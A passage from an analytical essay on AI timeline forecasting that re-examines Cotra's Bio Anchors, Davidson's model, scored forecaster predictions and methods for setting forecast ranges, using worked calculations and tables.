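| Physical compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

The estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. Correcting that estimate alone brings the forecast date to within a year and a half of the fully corrected one, which supports Alexander's view that one parameter caused most of the error.

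Cotra's caution explains only part of the mistake. If she had used the measured rate for image classifiers without slowing it, she would have assumed that algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, and the date in the table would have been 2038. That rate was still too low because the study measured progress towards an easy target, and she had little other evidence.

Cotra's estimate of physical compute was impressive. She expected a training run in 2025 to cost $1 billion, which at her projected prices would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growing GPT-3's compute at the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year for five years gives 1.9 × 10²⁶. The two figures differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with growth of several hundredfold. The measured rate depends on outsiders' estimates, which Kaplan has said are typically too high for Anthropic's models. If such overestimates grew over time across the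 field, physical compute grew by less than 3.6-fold a year and Cotra's error on algorithms was even larger.

Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model has a bigger miss, with growth of about 12-fold a year against a forecast of 2.5-fold. The measurements hardly differ from those in Alexander's table. Both put algorithmic progress at threefold a year, but the update has physical compute growing four- to fivefold, and four times three is 12. Most of the discrepancy lies in the forecast. Crox took 2.5 from the default settings of the interactive version of the model, where each year

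- world output grows by 3%;
- the share of output that goes to computer chips grows by 19%;
- the share of chips that developers use for AI training grows by 55%;
- the inputs to software research grow by 18%, and each doubling of these inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

The first three multiply to 1.9-fold growth in physical compute. The last gives about 1.23-fold algorithmic progress, for a combined 2.3-fold. A growing population and slowly improving hardware account for the rest of the 2.5-fold total.

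On these settings, Davidson underestimated annual growth in both physical compute and algorithms by a factor of two or a little more. Physical compute then accounts for over two-fifths of the error, so the idea that only one input was wrong fits Bio Anchors better than it fits Davidson's default settings.

### How the date moved to 2030

Alexander reports that entering Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model brings its AGI forecast forward to 2030. But the update included two changes, and only one used Epoch AI's numbers.

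| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The headline date of 2030 is the mean of these dates. In the earliest scenario, AI systems can do every economic task by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, that hasn't happened.

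The second change reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², almost four orders of magnitude. Crox estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and assumed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all tasks needs six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than AI that can do 1% of them. A system at 2.5% is already more than half an order of magnitude past the 1% level, so it needs about 5.3 more, which raises 10²⁷ to the new requirement.

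This is a sensible way to use new evidence, because it measures the remaining distance from existing systems instead of from brains. But the 2.5% is a guess from a plausible range of 1% to 10%, and Crox acknowledged that it was hard to support with data. METR found in 2024 that leading models did about as well as good researchers on tasks of half an hour to four hours, but we can't infer from this what share of all research they could take over. The corrected growth rates account for only about half of the shift from 2040, and a new estimate of the requirement accounts for the rest.

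### Was the method sound?

Alexander considers Bio Anchors a good method with one bad input, the rate of algorithmic progress. He thinks that progress since 2020 has come from compute, that researchers could measure algorithmic improvements as a multiplier on compute, and that the anchors fit both AI's progress so far and the distance it seems to have left. With the right rate, the 2020 forecast would have given roughly the dates many people expect now, which would have startled nearly everyone at the time.

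One critic replied that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part, and that careful work on the other inputs can't make up for a bad estimate of it. Suppose a forecaster multiplies five quantities, and each estimate is off by a factor of two in a random direction. The answer is typically off by a factor of only 2^√5, or about 4.7, because the errors partly cancel, which is why rough estimates often work. But if one of the five could be wrong by a factor of a trillion, so could the answer, however good the other four are. In Bio Anchors, prices, spending and algorithms had much smaller uncertainties than the requirement, whose central estimates ran from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

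The critic also wrote that Cotra got the requirement seriously wrong, but nobody knows yet whether that is true. The next table gives the year in which effective compute, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, would reach each anchor's central estimate.

| Anchor | Requirement (FLOP) | At the assumed 3.6× a year | At the measured 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 2027 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
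| Genome | 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, developers passed the lifetime anchor's central estimate around 2024 without producing transformative AI. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of 5%. Developers haven't reached the central estimate of any other anchor, so the first six years have tested only the bottom of her distribution. An AI boom on this scale is consistent with transformative AI requiring 10³¹ FLOP or 10⁴¹ FLOP, and also with no amount of compute being enough.

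Alexander tries to narrow the range with METR's time horizons. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were close to handling tasks that take a full day. He concludes this rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. The AI Futures team, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it seriously accelerated its own development. If that guess is right, he says, Cotra's horizons of seconds, hours and years were all off by at least a factor of ten.

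But METR and Cotra mean different things by "horizon". METR's is the length of a task that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is how long a model has to act during training before it gets feedback. Developers train language models mainly by having them predict the next token, which gives feedback almost immediately, yet the resulting models can do work that takes a person hours. This suggests that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra expected, which supports the short-horizon anchor. The evidence isn't decisive, because reinforcement learning on longer problems has also contributed.

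Alexander also points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel each other. If we keep only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the forecast barely changes. The median is therefore stable, but that doesn't show that the middle anchor is accurate, because two bad guesses on either side of it would cancel out in the same way.

In his 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave an example of a forecast that combines a good trend with a meaningless requirement. A Victorian scientist in 1858 wants to predict when people will build spaceships. Because the Moon travels through space, he assumes that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, which he believes to be 350 kilometres across. The largest ship, the *Great Eastern*, is about 200 metres long, and the length of the largest ship doubles every 18 years. The Moon is 1,750 times as long, or 10.8 doublings,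 so he predicts spaceships in 2052. Even if ships had kept to this trend for a century, the forecast would have been no better, because a spaceship doesn't need to be as big as the Moon.

Compute is a better guide to AI than a ship's length is to space travel, as Alexander argued in the same review. A programmer who knew nothing about Go strategy could in principle win by searching every possible game, so enough compute can replace knowledge, and more knowledge reduces the compute needed. Making a ship longer, by contrast, does not make it any more able to leave the Earth. This is a good reason to include compute in a forecast, but it doesn't establish whether AGI needs 10³¹ or 10⁴¹ FLOP.

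### Yudkowsky's score

Yudkowsky had predicted that new methods would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander found that this had not happened by February 2026. He counted two breaks in the trends, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. Cotra knew about the first, and Alexander thought the second was too small to count as a new paradigm.

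The critic disagreed about the second. GPT-5 took perhaps two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than a larger training run, the kind of change Yudkowsky said Cotra's model would miss. Another commenter answered that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

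The size of the gain supports Alexander. An earlier section estimated that the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was equivalent to about an 80-fold increase in training compute, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. That is large for a single step, but it is less than a sixth of the twelve orders in Cotra's calculation and equals about two years of growth at the measured rate. Yudkowsky's vaguer claim has done better. He expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would reach it quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime, and few forecasters now think 2050 is too early.

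Alexander also credits Cotra with betting correctly that progress would be smooth and measurable. But Cotra and Denain later found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall seven times faster in February 2026, the month he published. Part of the earlier flat stretch may be an artefact, but extrapolating the curve at the start of 2026 would have given a badly wrong forecast for the end of the year.

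Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's date reflected convention more than calculation. He cited "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Astral Codex Ten describes how Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts. A regression on all of them fitted the law badly. When he removed every forecast later than 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years out, but he admitted the cut-off was arbitrary.

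The suspicion is hard to test in Cotra's case. She had almost no choice of data on algorithms, but she could weight the anchors much more freely, and her own median had moved to 2040 by 2022. The corrected model is open to the same suspicion. Alexander observes that its date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", which shows only that it agrees with what people already think.

### Forecasters who didn't start from compute

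Most forecasters who used other methods also underestimated AI progress, which suggests that relying on compute was not Cotra's mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

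| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

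Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast missed by even more. The experts' worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

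Company leaders' forecasts did well by comparison. Todd thinks that anyone who took what the leaders expected within six months, and allowed six to 18 months for it, would have done pretty well. The leaders had seen unreleased models and knew how much compute their companies had ordered, though they also had an interest in sounding optimistic. Todd describes *AI 2027* as an especially aggressive scenario, though it set out the course of events its writers thought most likely. It was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. But even this scenario underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

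Forecasters were right about some things. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey forecasts for 2025 also look accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points.

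The two sets of results don't really conflict. The survey covered only the period to the end of 2025, when the best model had reached only about 40% on FrontierMath. Todd's biggest miss came from the rise to 94% over the next nine months, though models had passed his LiveCodeBench Pro forecast before that rise. Survey respondents were also better informed than the public, and perhaps more inclined to expect rapid progress.

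Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasting method. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by equal amounts, when low scores tend to rise by equal proportions. If scores have risen from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% is more likely to reach 20% than 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. Neither correction required information about compute. Over a year or two, the best guide was the recent trend in model capabilities.

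Compute was more useful over longer periods. The superforecasters of 2022, whose inputs Hadshar put into Cotra's model, expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, but it has grown about 2.5-fold every year. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, but she was much closer on spending, which affected the date more. She had asked how much a company could afford to spend on something so valuable, instead of how much companies had spent so far.

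### One run of history

None of this shows that compute caused the progress forecasters were trying to predict, because compute, money and the number of researchers in AI have all grown together since 2020. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and research staff 1.6-fold, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, then any quantity proportional to compute is also proportional to staff raised to the power 2.7 (1.6^2.7 is about 3.6). Compute and staff therefore explain the past equally well, but they give different forecasts for a year in which chips run short and companies keep hiring.

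Shulman accepted this point in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that if compute and labour were perfectly correlated, nobody could tell from the data which contributed more. He pointed to experiments with old and new software, and to shocks that changed hardware but not the workforce, such as the arrival of general-purpose programmable graphics chips. Such evidence is better than a few more years of the same trend, but there isn't much of it, and the comparisons of old and new algorithms in earlier sections don't all favour compute.

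Hindsight also makes the correctly forecast inputs look more predictable than they were. In 2020, the price of compute had recently been halving every three to four years, but Cotra chose an older, faster trend of 2.5 years, partly because she had heard good things about coming chips. Spending depended on events that nobody could have predicted by extending a trend. Meta released two chatbots in 2022 without starting an investment boom, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the same year, started one. If ChatGPT had failed too, investment might have grown far more slowly, and the superforecasters' estimate of spending might now look sensible. Cotra reasoned well about what companies could afford, but in that case reviewers would probably have given her less credit for the same reasoning.

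People also choose which old forecasts to re-examine. Bio Anchors gets a retrospective because the giant training runs it predicted took place. Moravec's 1974 plan relied on the same kind of hardware trend, and that trend continued, but few people remember the plan because nobody paid for the million chips it called for.

The next few years will test Cotra's estimate of the compute AGI requires more severely than the last six did. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass her short-horizon anchor around 2028 and her median of 10³⁵ FLOP around 2032. AGI between those years would be the first real evidence for her range. If developers pass 10³⁵ FLOP without building AGI, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress will have moved the forecast from a date that looked too late to one that was too early.

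## How wide the forecast should be

With the measured growth rates, the Bio Anchors calculation gives 2032 instead of 2042, but neither date comes with a range. How wide the range should be depends on what the forecaster doesn't know about algorithms. Algorithms may improve steadily at a rate nobody has measured well, they may improve in rare, large steps, or AGI may need a method that nobody has found.

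To compare these cases, suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and compute and algorithms each add half an order a year on average. Effective compute then grows by one order a year and closes the gap in year 12. An error of one order in effective compute moves the date by about one year.

### Unknown rates and large steps

Suppose first that algorithms improve steadily but the forecaster has the wrong rate. If the rate is 0.25 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the gap closes in year 16, four years later than forecast. If it is 0.75, the gap closes in the middle of year 10, only 2.4 years earlier than forecast. Equal errors in the rate have unequal effects because the wait is the gap divided by the rate. Hobbhahn accused Cotra of leaving out this uncertainty. It is also the easiest to reduce, since each year of measurements improves the estimate of a constant rate.

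Now suppose the forecaster knows the average rate exactly, but improvements come from separate discoveries at random times. The number of discoveries in T years follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If each discovery adds s orders and algorithms add r orders a year on average, researchers make r/s discoveries a year. The total gain then has a variance of s² × (r/s) × T, which gives

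spread = √(s × r × T)

With r at 0.5 and T at 12, steps of 0.1 orders give a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.8 orders, or 0.8 years. Researchers make around sixty discoveries in the twelve years, so good and bad luck mostly cancel. Steps of 2 orders give a spread of about 3.5 years, because researchers make only about three discoveries, and making one or five would not be unusual.

With two-order steps, the gap has a 14% chance of closing by year 8. Closing it that early takes four discoveries. With small steps, the chance is practically zero. In both cases, the gap closes in year 24 at the latest, even if nobody discovers anything, provided that compute keeps growing and existing methods keep improving with it.

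In the reconstruction by Gundlach's team, the Transformer's benefit at 2023 levels of compute was equivalent to increasing compute by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Steps of two orders of magnitude are therefore plausible, though the Transformer's gain arrived more gradually than the one in this example.

### Waiting for a missing insight

If existing methods would never reach AGI, progress will stop short of it until someone makes the missing discovery. Suppose compute will be sufficient in year 10, but there is a 40% chance that AGI also needs such a discovery. The late end of the forecast then depends almost entirely on how long that discovery might take.

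In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander took the nine years since the Transformer as the median wait for a comparable discovery. The reasoning behind this rule also gives the probability of longer or shorter waits. If today is a random moment between two discoveries, the nine years already past are equally likely to be any fraction of the full interval. The remaining wait exceeds t years only if that fraction is below 9/(9 + t), so the chance of still waiting after t years is 9/(9 + t).

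From year 10 onwards, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by year t is therefore 0.4 × 9/(9 + t). It falls to 10% in year 27 and to 5% only in year 63. If the discovery instead has the same chance of happening every year, with a mean wait of nine years, this chance is 0.4 × e^(−t/9), which falls much faster.

| Assumption about the wait | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
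| 9/(9 + t) | year 27 | year 63 | year 351 |
| Constant yearly chance, mean of nine years | year 12.5 | year 19 | year 33 |
| Constant yearly chance, median of nine years | year 18 | year 27 | year 48 |

The last row makes the comparison fairer by matching the medians, because a constant chance with a mean of nine years has a median of only about six. This removes some of the difference, but the first curve still has a much longer tail.

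That tail is fat because the yearly chance of discovery falls over time. It is 10% in the first year, about 5% after nine years without success, and 1.4% after 63. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. If the insight might take five years or a hundred, each year of failure makes the hundred more likely. Averaging constant-chance curves over an exponential distribution of possible rates, with a mean of one discovery every nine years, gives exactly 9/(9 + t).

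Forecasters could justify a constant chance if they knew the rate from many past discoveries and the amount of research stayed the same, but they have few discoveries to go on. Alexander's list of landmarks includes multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning at length in 2024. The gaps between these are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, and the items differ greatly in importance.

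The shrinking gaps suggest that the growth of the field matters too, and a rule based on calendar years leaves it out. If research effort has doubled every five years and continues to do so, applying the same rule to effort instead of time gives a 92% chance of AGI by year 10 and moves the 95th percentile from year 63 to year 13. Anyone who expects a tail lasting many decades must think that effort will stop growing, or that extra researchers won't help much with this problem.

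The forecast's tail of late dates could be thin or fat. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project cited slower growth in compute and human labour as one reason uncertainty spreads over so many distant years. Adding people also may not help solve a problem that nobody can yet state. The thinner tail seems more appropriate for a well-defined problem that many groups are working on, such as continual learning. If no one has thought to look for the missing insight, the fat tail is the safer assumption.

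### Early and late tails

Large steps widen a forecast toward earlier dates, while missing insights widen it toward later ones. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the gap closes in year 12 on average, and adds a 40% chance that AGI also needs an insight. If it does, the chance that the insight is still missing after t years is 9/(9 + t).

| Assumption | AGI by year 8 | By year 12 | By year 16 | After year 24 |
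|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.1 orders | under 0.1% | 52% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| Steps of 2 orders | 14% | 58% | 91% | 0% |
| Steps of 0.1 orders, possible missing insight | under 0.1% | 43% | 86% | 11% |
| Steps of 2 orders, possible missing insight | 11% | 48% | 78% | 11% |

Between the first row and the last, the median moves only from year 12 to year 12.5, but the chance of AGI by year 8 and the chance that it takes more than 24 years each rise from almost nothing to 11%. Greater uncertainty about algorithms therefore isn't a reason to expect AGI later. Adding ten years to the date because of that uncertainty allows for a missing insight but ignores the possibility of a leap.

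The philosopher Toby Ord recommends distributions with this general shape in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. One of his examples is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

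Ord's main argument is that well-informed people disagree, so nobody should be confident that the others are wrong. This is a good reason to avoid a narrow range, but the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to exactly how wide the range should be. Many forecasters use the same trends, so they could all be making the same mistake, and some disagree only because they define AGI differently.

### How often technologies leap

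AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) provides evidence on large jumps outside AI, drawn from 38 technological trends. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation classes a jump as large if it was worth at least 100 years, and as robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

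Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends and accounted for an average of 14% of total progress. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. But AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general. The two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around the time of AlexNet, contained no jump of even ten years.

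The smoothness of those two trends is weaker evidence against large algorithmic steps than it seems. In the worked example, algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so a two-order step is equal to only four years of progress, too few for the study to have counted it. A ten-year jump would take five orders, and a hundred-year jump would take fifty, which is far more than the 18 orders between GPT-3 and Cotra's evolution anchor. The study is more relevant to a discovery that cuts the compute requirement by a factor of a million, which would be equal to twelve years of progress.

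The base rate also depends heavily on the unit chosen. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or roughly 1% over twelve years. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, so if AI sets four new records a year, the chance of at least one over those twelve years is 49%. The share of total progress is easier to apply to a fast-moving field. If 14% of algorithmic progress came from leaps, they would supply a little under one of the six orders of magnitude that algorithms contribute by year 12. That justifies giving some weight to very large leaps, but not a forecast that depends on one.

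In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) noticed that jumps often came with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends Grace studied had at least one sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a jump in 1987. Grace described this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the formula for random steps underestimates the chance of early dates, because one jump would make further rapid progress more likely.

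Some jumps were also foreseeable. Aircraft improved gradually after 1903, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole way at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who tracked the range of aircraft as well as the record could have seen the jump coming. A forecaster who watches only whether AI can replace researchers might be surprised in the same way if AI improves gradually at the tasks that make up research.

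### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecast can also be too narrow because it rules out early dates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. It lists ten steps that must all happen by 2043 and multiplies their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

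| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
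| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The multiplication is correct, but the product of ten moderate probabilities is always small. Their geometric mean here is 58%. For the product to reach 50%, the mean would have to be 93%, which sounds overconfident for almost any claim about technology. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who refuse to give such high probabilities can make anything seem nearly impossible. Its example is Donald Trump's 2016 nomination, which prediction markets gave a 75% chance in late March. That implied he had something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did.

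High probabilities for late steps are often right because a world where the earlier steps succeeded would be unusual. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes the argument that people find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when they only imagine those successes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and assumed that, in a world close to AGI, companies would build chip factories much faster and wars and regulation would be more likely.

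A critic raised a harder problem in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. The steps aren't all separate requirements, since unexpectedly good results in one area can make up for poor results in another. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by calculating the chance that each of the five is above its own. That gives 1 in 32, when the right answer is 1 in 2. The worked example has the same structure. Suppose compute and algorithms each have an even chance of adding at least six orders of magnitude by year 12. The chance that both do is 1 in 4, but the chance that they add the required twelve in total is about even, because one can make up for a shortfall in the other.

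The authors replied that their probabilities were conditional, so they had already accounted for this. That is partly true of the 16% for running costs. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need within four orders of magnitude of that. Today's hardware was about five orders too expensive, and they expected it to improve by no more than about two, leaving it three orders short. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that AGI needs at least three orders less than the brain is 17%, close to their figure. So this step already allows for very efficient algorithms making up for slow hardware.

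But the result depends heavily on their estimate for the brain, which is about five orders of magnitude above the central figure Cotra used. Lowering it by five orders turns the shortfall into a surplus of two, which raises the probability for this step from 16% to 74% and the overall estimate to 1.8%. AGI would then need far fewer chips, so the 46% probability for chip production should rise too. Setting that to 90% brings the overall estimate to 3.6%.

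The steps also overlap. When the critic asked what the first step's 60% meant, the authors answered that it was the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. The first step therefore includes part of the risk that learning will be too slow or computation too expensive, which the next two steps also cover.

Even someone who finds the ten steps convincing should give a probability higher than 0.4%. The paper was an entry in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. A forecaster who gives 90% weight to the ten-step model and 10% to a model that predicts a 30% chance arrives at 3.4%, and 3 percentage points of that come from the model they consider unlikely to be right.

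### Combining compute with capability trends

The main alternative to a compute model is to extend the trend in AI capabilities. Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their capability scale to October 2028 and got a score of 4.4, which corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They didn't need to estimate compute or algorithms, but they warned that the method leaves out what drives the trend, so it can't predict a slowdown in spending, for example.

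A forecaster who extends a trend also has to decide what score counts as AGI, which can be as hard as estimating the compute requirement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could replace an AI developer's entire coding staff. One of its 33 parameters controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing that parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

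Kwa built a model with eight parameters that leaves out the time horizon. In the model, algorithmic efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, and the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, with two exceptions. Someone could deliberately slow progress, or growth in compute and labour could slow around 2030 without anyone finding a new architecture or another useful way to spend resources. The second exception is close to the case of a missing insight, which is the main source of late dates, so the narrow range applies only if the forecast excludes that case.

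A forecast can also combine compute and capability trends in a single model, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does. This is better than averaging two separate forecasts when compute growth is about to change, because extending the capability trend assumes that compute will keep growing as before.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the team behind the AI Futures Model, combined three ways of setting the capability needed to automate coding, based on the time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster chose their own weights. They weighted the speedup of programmers most heavily because they had a clearer idea of what level would be enough and expected it to grow more regularly. The time horizon is easier to measure, and revenue is the least direct evidence of coding ability.

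These are sensible criteria, but the weights should also depend on the forecast's length. Trends can change speed, as the Epoch Capabilities Index did in 2024, and the resulting error is larger in longer forecasts. Suppose a trend forecast is typically wrong by a third of its length, and the compute model has the errors from the earlier discussion of Hobbhahn, which were five orders of magnitude for the compute requirement and 0.1 orders of magnitude a year for the rate of algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and each method's weight is inversely proportional to its squared error, the weights are as follows.

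| Length of forecast | Error of the trend | Error of the compute model | Weight on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 5.0 years | 96% |
| 15 years | 5 years | 5.2 years | 52% |
| 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years | 25% |

The exact weights depend on guesses about the errors, but their direction fits the forecasting record. The compute model has an advantage only for dates so distant that both methods are very uncertain.

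Once the weights are chosen, averaging the two probability distributions is safer than treating the forecasts as independent measurements of the same date. Growing compute has driven much of the trend in capabilities, so a mistake about future compute could affect both forecasts, and combining them shouldn't make anyone much more certain. Suppose one forecast is centred on year 8 and the other on year 16, each with a standard deviation of four years. Both methods give a combined forecast centred on year 12. Treating the forecasts as independent gives a standard deviation of 2.8 years, narrower than either forecast alone, while averaging the distributions gives 5.7 years.

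The same problem affected the August update. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project called a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the methods share most of one model, including its projections of compute and labour, and the same people guessed the parameters. The forecasters said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the parameters, but might still have been biased towards their existing views.

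The forecast should also allow for the possibility that every model in the mixture is wrong. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved the model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In the August update, another forecaster thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were overconfident and reduced them to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of a date after January 2035.

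Both adjustments make late dates more likely, though unknown mistakes could also mean that early dates are more likely than the forecast shows. AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Replacing its 2025 model with the AI Futures Model moved its median for automated coding about three to five years later. Three months after that, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An 80% interval only a few years wide is too narrow when a year of new evidence and better modelling can move the median by several years.
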